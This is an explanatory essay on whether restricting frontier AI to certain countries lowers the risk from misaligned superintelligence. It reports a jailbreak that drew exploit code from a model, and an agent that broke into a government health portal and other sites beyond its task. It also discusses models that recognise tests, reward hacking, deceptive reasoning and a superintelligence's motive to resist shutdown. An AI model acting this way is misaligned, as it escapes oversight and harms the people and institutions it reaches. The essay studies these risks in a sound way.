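# Does restricting AI to some countries reduce the risk from misaligned superintelligence? The arguments that it does not

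## What does restricting AI to some countries mean, and which risk is at stake?

Restricting AI by country means letting some countries build the most capable AI systems and trying to stop the others. The United States has gone furthest. It controls the export of advanced AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China, and for eighteen days in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using an American company's two most powerful models. Officials mostly defend such measures as a way to keep military rivals behind. Others support them because they fear that a future system will escape its builders' control, and they would rather few countries try to build one than many. Critics reply that such a system would threaten everyone, whichever country built it, so choosing which countries may build it does not remove the danger.

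The frontier is the most capable AI at a given time, and a non-frontier actor is a state, company or group that cannot build it. A restriction allows only some countries, called permitted countries, to build frontier AI; the rest are called excluded countries. The lead is how far ahead the permitted countries are, measured in time.

### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Writers differ on where AGI begins. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans, and they mention a few writers who think it is already here. This disagreement matters less here because the argument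 about restriction concerns superintelligence, which they imagine might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

In some recent documents, American officials use "super intelligence" to mean roughly what "AI" meant a year earlier, without implying that the machines outthink people. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), for example, is a press release about chips and servers that data centres already use. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

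An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. This can happen even if nobody acts maliciously or makes a serious mistake. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they want, but the reward only approximates what they want. A system rewarded when its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, or to pass the tests by any available trick. Many different goals would produce behaviour that looks right, and developers mostly cannot see which one the system has acquired. The difference may appear only later, in a situation that training did not cover. Testing helps less than it should because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

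Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, contain or switch off an AI system. Misalignment alone does not cause it, because engineers can shut down a weak misaligned system and try again. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent shutdown and acquire resources, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. It could harm people without hating them, by taking the land, energy or materials they depend on.

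It is still unclear how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 per cent or higher. But the question covered systems well short of superintelligence, so the figure is weaker evidence for a catastrophe than it looks. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

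Two other dangers are also often called "AI risk". Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI that obeys them. Domination is one state's use of obedient AI to impose its will on the rest. Suppose a very capable system shuts down a country's power grid. If a criminal gang told it to, this is misuse. If a hostile government told it to, to force a surrender, this is a step towards domination. If nobody told it to and nobody can make it stop, humans have lost control. Rendall and colleagues describe the difference between domination and loss of control in terms of international relations: a state with superintelligence might place itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped might take that place itself.

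The distinction matters because a policy can work against one of these dangers and do nothing about another. Keeping a dangerous tool from hostile governments is an obvious way to reduce misuse. The same policy looks like protection against domination to people in the permitted countries, but it looks alarming to people outside them. Loss of control differs from both because it can begin with a well-meaning builder and no hostile users. Solving it would not remove the other two dangers, since a perfectly aligned system controlled by a tyrant does what the tyrant wants.

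### Four forms of restriction

The most established form of restriction is to deny excluded countries the specialised chips used to train AI. Developers need huge numbers of these chips to train frontier models, and few companies can design or make them, so a government with power over those companies can limit who gets them. American rules now cover rented computing as well as shipped hardware. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a legal briefing, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries.

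A government can also deny access to finished models, by restricting either the export of their weights or their use over the internet. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy of them and the necessary chips can run the model without asking its maker. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended export controls to weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends it requests and gets back answers without having a copy of the weights.

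It is less obvious how cutting off online access stops anyone from *building* AI. The main link is distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how a group of users sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. To the extent that distillation works, customers in an excluded country can use their access to build more capable models of their own.

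A third form would copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. That treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967. The other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. In exchange, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. No such treaty exists for AI, but one would license a few builders, send inspectors to check that nobody else was training frontier systems, and offer the remaining countries a share of the benefits. The main difference from chip controls is that the excluded countries would have agreed to their exclusion.

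Finally, a group of allied states could form a coalition, pooling chips, money and researchers to stay ahead of everyone else. Supporters hope the members would use part of their lead to work on safety. In practice the forms overlap, because a coalition would probably use chip controls to keep its lead, and a licensing treaty would need some way to track chips.

In all four, someone keeps building more capable AI. A restriction therefore differs from a halt, which requires every country to stop, including those in the lead.

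### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Only one government is known to have barred foreigners from particular frontier models, and it did so briefly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model, inside or outside the United States. "Foreign" here meant anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company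 disobeyed. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government's reasons for acting are less clear. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, and its report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says the formal reason was officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Lutnick did not explain what such users would do with them. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that the provision he cited concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*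 (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and adds that BIS had for years told industry that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

The immediate trigger seems to have been a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An unnamed official in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved it, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of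 BIS, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that it had not gone through, or needed, a review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had exposed no special ability. In its own tests, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including much weaker models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the ability that Amazon's researchers had drawn out was already available in China. Anthropic had a stake in the result of these tests, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The tests also don't fully address the government's worry, because one harmless jailbreak is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities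 better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that someone will probably find a jailbreak that removes safeguards across the board.

The order ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the ban. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks they now presented, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and prompt warning of serious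 jailbreaks. The government can still issue such orders, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

Lutnick said he feared foreign spies, and Anthropic responded about hackers and safeguards. Both were talking about misuse, meaning what people might do with a model that follows their instructions. The order did not limit what Anthropic could train next, although it kept the company's foreign staff away from the two models for two weeks, which may have slowed some research. The episode is good evidence of how hard it is to sort users by nationality, but it provides almost no evidence on whether restriction protects anyone from a superintelligence that escapes its makers.

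### The argument and its two conclusions

The argument that restriction does not remove this risk runs as follows.

1. The chance that a superintelligence is misaligned depends on the methods and care of its developers, and not on their nationality.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would endanger every country, including those that build nothing.
3. A restriction leaves at least one builder at work.
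4. So a restriction is not enough to protect any country from a misaligned superintelligence.

Step 3 is close to true by definition, because a policy that left nobody building AI would be a halt. Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims, and people dispute both.

The claim that restricting AI to some countries is "not enough" can mean two things. The strong conclusion is that a restriction leaves the chance of a catastrophic loss of control unchanged. The weak conclusion is that a restriction lowers the chance but leaves it too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction cuts the chance from 20 per cent to 15. The strong conclusion is then false, but the weak one is true for anybody who finds 15 per cent intolerable.

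Even if all four steps hold, they support only the weak conclusion. To reach the strong one, a critic needs the demanding extra assumption that a restriction doesn't affect the risk in any other way, such as by changing how many builders there are, how fast they go, or how much time the leader has to spare. The weak conclusion is also open to dispute because of the words "too high". Two people who agree on both numbers can still disagree about how much danger is acceptable and how bad the alternatives would be.

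Which conclusion is right matters for policy. If the strong one is right, restriction can be justified only as protection against misuse or domination. If only the weak one is right, a government has reason to keep its restriction and look for additional measures, up to and including a halt. Much of the public debate confuses the two conclusions. Critics show that restriction leaves a serious risk but then argue as if it achieved nothing, while defenders show that it achieves something and treat that as enough.

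## Does the developer's nationality change the chance that a superintelligence is misaligned?

Step 1 of the argument is that the chance of misalignment depends on a developer's methods and care, not its nationality. The case for this starts with how developers train AI systems.

### How training can produce unintended goals

A language model starts with random weights. Developers first have it guess the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each guess an algorithm nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the guess. Later they give the model tasks, such as fixing a program or answering a customer, and score its attempts. The algorithm then nudges the weights towards behaviour that scored well. Developers choose how to score the attempts, but nobody writes a goal into the model.

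Suppose a company wants a model that gives sound financial advice. It can't wait thirty years to find out whether each piece of advice was sound, so it pays people to rate the answers. Each rating, R, is the real value of the advice, V, plus the raters' error, E. Training pushes R up, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish gains in V from gains in E. At first the model's answers are nonsense, and the easiest way to raise the rating is to give better advice. Once the advice is decent, improving it gets harder, and it may be easier to raise the rating by sounding confident or agreeing with the customer. A more capable model also has more ways to raise E, including some that the raters would never notice.

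The problem would remain even if the raters were perfect and E were zero for every answer in training. A model whose goal is to give sound advice will score well, but so will one whose goal is to win the raters' approval, and so will one with an unrelated goal that gives good answers to keep the developers from altering it. The training algorithm uses only answers and scores, which are the same for all three models. It may still favour one of these goals, perhaps because the weights can encode it more simply. The models may behave differently only when a customer asks for advice that no rater will check.

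Developers can stage such a situation and watch how the model behaves, but the model may recognise the test. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves well in all of those. Developers will then see bad behaviour in at most 5 per cent of tests, even if the model would behave badly at every real opportunity. Penalising those failures may improve the model's score by removing the bad goal, or by teaching the model to recognise the other 5 per cent of tests.

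None of this is specific to a country. American and Chinese developers both use deep learning, which has dominated the field for at least a decade, as Rendall and colleagues note. They also share a good deal of training data. Chinese developers probably need the English-language internet to get enough text, and where they distil American models, they may copy some of those models' tendencies as well as their capabilities.

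A government can still affect what goes into training. It can dictate what a model says about politics, pay for safety tests or forbid a release. In each case, nationality matters because it affects a decision about how to build the system, and another government could make the same decision.

### The claim that the builder makes no difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the broadest version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They predict that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding (quoted in a Lawfare article on the book). This prediction depends on the builder's methods and understanding, not its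 country. It would not apply to a builder with a far deeper understanding of AI, wherever that builder was based.

If failure is practically certain for every developer, nationality makes no difference. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) states the thesis a little more mildly, calling loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI. A default can have exceptions, and some countries might be more likely than others to avoid it. So anyone who thinks failure is likely but not certain needs a separate reason to believe that all developers face the same odds.

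Vladimir Nesov expects the outcome of an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that might follow once AI systems can improve AI, to be a random draw from "approximately the same distribution regardless of who sets off the intelligence explosion". He wrote this in a comment on Tomás B.'s *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a LessWrong forum post that compares AGI under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) with AGI under the US government. His reasons are that the "science" of alignment (the quotation marks are his) is in a very poor state, and that nobody has the will to wait the few centuries he thinks caution would require.

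Nesov's version can be true at any level of risk, whether two builders each face a 30 per cent chance of disaster or are both certain to fail. But it is easier to overturn, because both of his reasons depend on present conditions. A country that made a breakthrough in alignment and kept it secret would face better odds than its rivals, and so would a country that was willing to wait. Nesov thinks the geopolitical situation will influence how AGIs behave before superintelligence arrives, but he finds it less plausible that the intentions of the people in charge would have a lasting effect on the superintelligence.

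### Comparing American and Chinese models

Existing models are a poor guide to a superintelligence, but they allow some comparison between countries. One theory predicts that Chinese models will be worse aligned. China requires models to follow the official line on politically sensitive subjects, so Chinese developers in effect reward their models for giving false or incomplete answers. This training might make a model better at lying, which would make any misalignment harder to detect.

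*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a forum post of June 2026, found little evidence that the developer's nationality matters. In the most recent comparison its author could find of open models, which anyone can download, a Chinese model, GLM-5, had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5 per cent. The only American models compared were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at 46.77 per cent, and GPT-OSS-20B, at 58.65 per cent. These rates are weak evidence that Chinese models are more honest than American ones, because the post doesn't describe the test and two models from one company can't represent American AI. The two OpenAI models also differ by almost twelve points, although the same developer made both.

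The post also cites a test of how well models can deceive, as opposed to how often they do. Several older models played LieCraft, a cooperative game in which players have hidden roles. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the best at deceiving, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o and then Qwen 2.5, the best Chinese model. If censorship had trained Chinese models to be unusually good liars, they should have done better. The ranking seems to reflect general ability more, although results from such old models are weak evidence about current ones.

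One finding gives the theory some support. Researchers who audited DeepSeek found that the model often included politically sensitive material in its internal reasoning but omitted or rephrased it in the final answer. Replying to a reader, the post's author calls this censorship rather than deception and compares it to an American model's refusal to explain how to cook methamphetamine. The comparison holds only in part, because an open refusal makes it clear that the model is withholding something, while a rephrased answer hides the omission. A developer who rewards such answers trains the model to tell people something different from what it worked out, and it would be rash to assume that the model will do this only on political topics. Chinese rules encourage this kind of training, but developers in other countries, including the United States, could produce the same result by rewarding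 tactful evasion.

Some people cite another set of figures as evidence that Chinese AI is less safe. The technology company Cisco sent harmful requests to several models and counted how often they failed to block them. DeepSeek's R1 failed every time, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed 96 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 86 per cent of the time. When a commenter cited these figures in reply to Tomás B., another commenter, Stephen Fowler, pointed out that all three models had done equally badly on chemical and biological requests. The bigger problem is that Cisco was measuring misuse. Obeying harmful requests makes a model dangerous, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model has goals of its own. Even as a measure of misuse, the figures show a larger gap between the two American models (ten points) than between Meta's and DeepSeek's (four points).

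### Nationality as a stand-in for care

A supporter of restriction can reasonably reply that nationality, even if it has no direct effect on training, may indicate how careful a developer is likely to be. Jackson Wagner argues this in the discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*. He thinks people jump too quickly to what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, when they should first ask whether the country's laboratories are likely to produce one.

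Wagner asks where to find Chinese equivalents of the American and British government institutes for AI safety, and of independent groups such as METR, which tests frontier models. He also asks which eminent Chinese scientists have publicly warned about extinction, whether any employees of Chinese developers have resigned in protest, and whether those developers have published safety plans as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. He suggests that a developer with no plan for aligning a superintelligence is less likely to align one.

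Erich Grunewald argues in the same discussion that China's censorship and state control of the media make it less likely that the world would hear about a reckless decision or a near miss. The United States has courts, a free press, elections and non-profit groups that might force a developer or a government to change course. Another commenter objects that leading developers publish little wherever they are. The objection is fair for technical papers but misses most of Grunewald's argument, because a journalist or an employee who resigns can expose a problem the company would never have published.

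Wagner's picture of China was incomplete even when he wrote in April 2025. Mitchell Porter replied with the summary of a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China. Concordia had counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. Some of this work evaluated power-seeking, which bears directly on loss of control. China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks. Porter concluded that China had a debate about AI safety, which sometimes extended to extinction, but that it was much less prominent than the American one. In the June 2026 post, the author agrees that Chinese developers seem to put less time and care into safety, but found no compelling evidence that their models are less safe in practice as a result.

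It is also unclear how much a national lead in safety research helps, because developers everywhere can use a method once a researcher publishes it. Countries can still differ in how willing their developers are to apply the method when it costs money or delays a release, and in their governments' power to require it. They can also differ in security, which matters because a careful developer's work may do little good if somebody steals the weights and runs them carelessly.

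The evidence on willingness is more mixed than Wagner's list suggests. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* gives several examples of China putting other aims ahead of speed. China has turned down advanced American chips to protect its own chip industry, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. The post also cites signs of Chinese rules against psychological harm from chatbots that are stricter than anything in the West. In 2026 Anthropic, often considered one of the more careful American developers, dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and they think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

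These examples show that an authoritarian government can slow AI companies down when it wants to, but not whether it would want to in time. They also don't prove that China is the more careful country. Rules about jobs, chatbots and political speech do little to help developers check a model's goals, and a government that turns down foreign chips may simply want its own chip industry to win a longer race.

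One argument that nationality matters comes from a post that draws on Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics. The post suggests that the CCP has a selfish reason to fear a superintelligence, because a party determined to have no rivals would see a system it could not command as a threat to its rule. The post says the party seems to plan to place officials in government agencies and private companies to watch for such a system. If so, people who distrust the CCP's motives might have more reason to trust it to stop a rogue AI.

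The history of authoritarian governments makes this less comforting. The post's author cites Chernobyl and expects that an official who saw a problem would often ignore it or order a superficial fix, because nobody wants to be the troublemaker. China has punished people who spoke publicly about real problems, so a worried engineer would have to report concerns privately to superiors and hope that somebody listened. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argues that autocrats will be cautious because they fear any opposition. GeneSmith replies that fear of a rival led the Soviet Union to take enormous risks with its biological weapons programme. Competition could also make developers in a democracy less careful.

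Differences within each country make nationality an even weaker guide. "There's more variance within countries than between countries," a commenter called robo writes in the same discussion. Robo then raises the objection that individual differences average out in a large organisation, so a hundred random Americans would predictably write different rules for an AI from a hundred random Chinese people. David Higgs replies that AI companies don't choose their staff at random, and that a hundred Google employees would give different answers from a hundred ordinary Americans.

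Higgs's point matters more for misalignment than for most questions about national character. If one company builds the first superintelligence, the risk depends on how careful that company is in that project, not on the national average. A restriction by country permits even the least careful developer in a permitted country, unless domestic law restrains that developer. It also excludes any careful developer in an excluded country.

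### How much depends on the difficulty of alignment

All of this assumes that a developer's care can affect whether a superintelligence is aligned. In the discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, JenniferRM strongly prefers American AGI to Chinese AGI, but concedes that her preference would be pointless if alignment turned out to be impossible or too hard.

A simple model shows how the pieces fit together. Let there be three possibilities:

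- With probability h, alignment is so hard that careful and careless builders both fail.
- With probability e, it is so easy that both succeed.
- With probability m, it lies in between, and a careful builder succeeds with probability a and a careless one with the lower probability b.

These probabilities satisfy h + e + m = 1. Care lowers the risk only in the middle case, so it lowers the overall risk by m(a − b). Now suppose that the first builder would be careful with probability p if it came from the permitted country and q if it came from the excluded one. The permitted country's advantage is then

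m × (a − b) × (p − q).

All three factors must be substantial for nationality to matter much. In an invented example, h is 50 per cent, e is 20 per cent and m is 30 per cent, and in the middle case a careful builder succeeds 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 40 per cent. Care then cuts the overall risk from 68 per cent to 56 per cent, or 12 percentage points. If the permitted country's builder has a 70 per cent chance of being careful and the excluded country's has a 50 per cent chance, the risk is 59.6 per cent for the permitted country and 62 per cent for the excluded one, a difference of only 2.4 points.

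With other numbers, the answer is very different. If m is 90 per cent and the other two factors are each 60 percentage points, the permitted country's advantage is about 32 points, large enough that a sensible government would take it into account. So the mechanics of training alone aren't enough to establish the independence claim. Yudkowsky and Soares reach it by taking h to be close to 1. Nesov's low opinion of the science suggests that m is small, or that a and b are close together. The evidence about American and Chinese developers is mainly about p − q, and it supports at most a modest gap in America's favour, though even that is somewhat doubtful.

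Step 1 therefore holds as literally stated, because in this model nationality affects the risk only through care. But a government that can't observe care directly could reasonably use nationality as a rough guide to it, as an insurer uses a driver's age. Nationality is less useful as a guide the more the government knows about each developer, and a government can usually learn far more about developers in its own country than about those abroad.

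The model also overstates the benefit of restriction by treating it as a choice between two builders. Grunewald points out that policy rarely offers a choice between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is between the United States building AGI 6 to 12 months ahead of China and building it 3 to 6 months ahead.

### Who would control a superintelligence that obeys

Much of the argument about American and Chinese AI is about domination. Tomás B. thinks talk of a national race is probably wrongheaded because of the danger from AI itself. But for the sake of argument, he grants that AGI will serve the interests of a great power and asks why a foreigner should prefer that power to be the United States. Most of the replies compare the two countries' elections, free speech, treatment of minorities and sharing of wealth.

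Those comparisons matter a great deal if the superintelligence obeys its developers. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether the Chinese Communist Party might become less repressive if superintelligence made it so secure that speech could no longer threaten it. Its author tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than in China today, but admits that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control. Anyone frightened by that prospect has a serious reason to want China excluded. That reason does not apply to a superintelligence that ignores its developers, because it would not carry out the party's wishes or anyone else's.

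If alignment turns out to be easy, careful and careless developers will both succeed, so their nationality will not affect the chance of misalignment. This is also the case in which nationality has the most effect on who rules.

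## Is a country that builds no frontier AI any safer?

Step 2 of the argument is that a misaligned superintelligence would endanger every country, including those that build no frontier AI. Few industrial accidents spread harm so widely. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, people in and around the plant suffered most. The wind carried fallout as far as Scandinavia and Britain, but the dose generally fell with distance. A country could lower its risk by building no reactors, and its risk would be lower still if its neighbours built none either.

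### Why distance would give little protection

A copy of an AI system works as well on another continent as the original does, whereas radioactive material from a reactor accident disperses and decays as it travels. A misaligned system that expected its developer to shut it down would have a reason to put copies where neither the developer nor its government could reach them. A country with large data centres and no frontier developer might be a good place for those copies.

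Practical limits make it much harder for current AI systems to copy themselves to other countries. Frontier models need racks of specialised chips, so relatively few buildings could run one, and somebody might notice an enormous file leaving the network or an unexplained computing bill. These limits would matter less for a superintelligence, which might outwit the people watching for it and find ways to run on less hardware.

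A country without suitable chips would still be exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere, which could reach the country's banks, ports and power grid over the internet or pay people there to act for it. If it went on to take land, energy or materials, it would have no reason to stop at a border that no government could enforce.

This reasoning assumes that the system is too capable for engineers to switch off. A weaker one would cause only a local accident. The reasoning also assumes that more resources or security would help the system achieve its goals. A system whose goals could be met inside one building might leave most of the world alone, although it could still have reason to disarm anyone able to switch it off. If both assumptions hold, loss of control harms every country, and a game-theoretic model of the race can include that harm in every player's payoff, whoever built the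 system.

### What a country avoids by not building

A country that builds no frontier AI avoids two risks. Its own developers cannot cause a local accident with a frontier system, and rivals have no frontier AI project there to attack. The second risk is plausible. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, discusses how a state that feared losing the race might strike first, with missiles or more quietly through cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. A country that makes chips or hosts data centres for a frontier developer remains partly exposed, since an attacker may want to destroy those too.

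A country that builds no frontier AI still faces danger from AI built elsewhere. A builder abroad can lose control of its system, two builders can go to war, the winner of a race can dominate everyone else, and criminals can misuse a model that somebody else made. Staying out of the race helps the rest of the world only if the country would otherwise have built something dangerous. If the country could never have reached the frontier, staying out changes almost nothing, and a national law against superintelligence would ban something nobody there was making.

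### The Medicare portal

Australia has no frontier developer, but on 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. The model was acting as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps by itself with tools such as a web browser. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes the task as health research. OpenAI says the breach was accidental and the model was searching for answers during an evaluation.

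The company found out in August, while reviewing its records after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), it told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public later that month.

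On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but should have spoken sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

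The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records, and Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also told the inquiry that alarms now go off if a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. He said this had let OpenAI warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

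The case shows that a misaligned system can affect a country that had no part in building it. Human hackers break into foreign systems every day, but nobody intended this intrusion, and the victim learned of it only because the developer wrote to them. The case is not evidence that superintelligence is near or would behave the same way. OpenAI had not fully lost control either, because it could still stop the model and change how it was trained.

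### Middle powers in a race

Australia is what writers on AI policy call a middle power. Chatham House, a London think tank, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop and govern it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines it more precisely as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate how a model is made, but has enough of a market or enough influence to affect how it is used. Such a government can set conditions for selling a model to its citizens, but those conditions would not have covered the model that opened the Medicare data, because OpenAI had not released it.

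Middle powers can hardly join the race to build frontier AI, because no coalition of them could match American spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites an estimate that private AI investment in the United States was nearly $286 billion in 2025. It also forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI.

The bleakest account of their position comes from Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They assume that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development, and that AI progress is fast enough to automate most AI research. From then on, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow until it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to overwhelm every other state. Superpowers foresee this and race to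 superintelligence. The race ends in one of three ways:

- one superpower achieves lasting dominance over everyone else;
- a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a major war;
- a builder loses control of its AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power over the future.

Middle powers can do little to prevent any of these on their own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a race by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them if a superpower went too far. But the superpower might not believe the threat, because "too far" would be hard to define exactly and the threat would leave no room for a smaller response.

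The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope it wins. For this to work, the superpower must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's sovereignty, although nothing would force it to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superpower has a 60 per cent chance of coming first and that each of the other three steps has an 80 per cent chance of going well if the earlier ones have. The wager then succeeds about 31 per cent of the time.

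If the patron excludes its rivals so thoroughly that it is certain to come first, the ally's chance rises to 51 per cent. This is a real gain, but the restriction has improved only the first of the four steps. Unless it also affects the others, the ally is still about as likely to lose as to win.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that being ahead in AI helps a country get further ahead. If rivals can steal or distil the leader's models, or if research stalls for lack of chips, a country may never get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research. The third ending does not need this assumption, because a builder can lose control of a superintelligence without having a lead.

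*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up by the same group, proposes an agreement among middle powers. Members would refuse to sell AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and would punish dangerous research with penalties rising from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat such research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. The group concedes that even total isolation may not deter a superpower that thinks victory is close.

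The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers should use regulation to constrain frontier developers at all. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, he thinks domestic rules were always a marginal way to do so and are now counterproductive. He may be right about one country acting alone, but Amadori's group is relying on many countries acting together, and no coalition of that size has yet tried.

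### What they asked for at the United Nations

Many of these countries stated their position at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, though some accounts say 22 countries. Albanese signed, as did the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

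The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and pointed to systems that had recently got into real-world networks without permission. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, which might have shortened Australia's twelve-week wait. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI passed certain thresholds. According to the Greek news site enikos.gr, Stubb told Politico he would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

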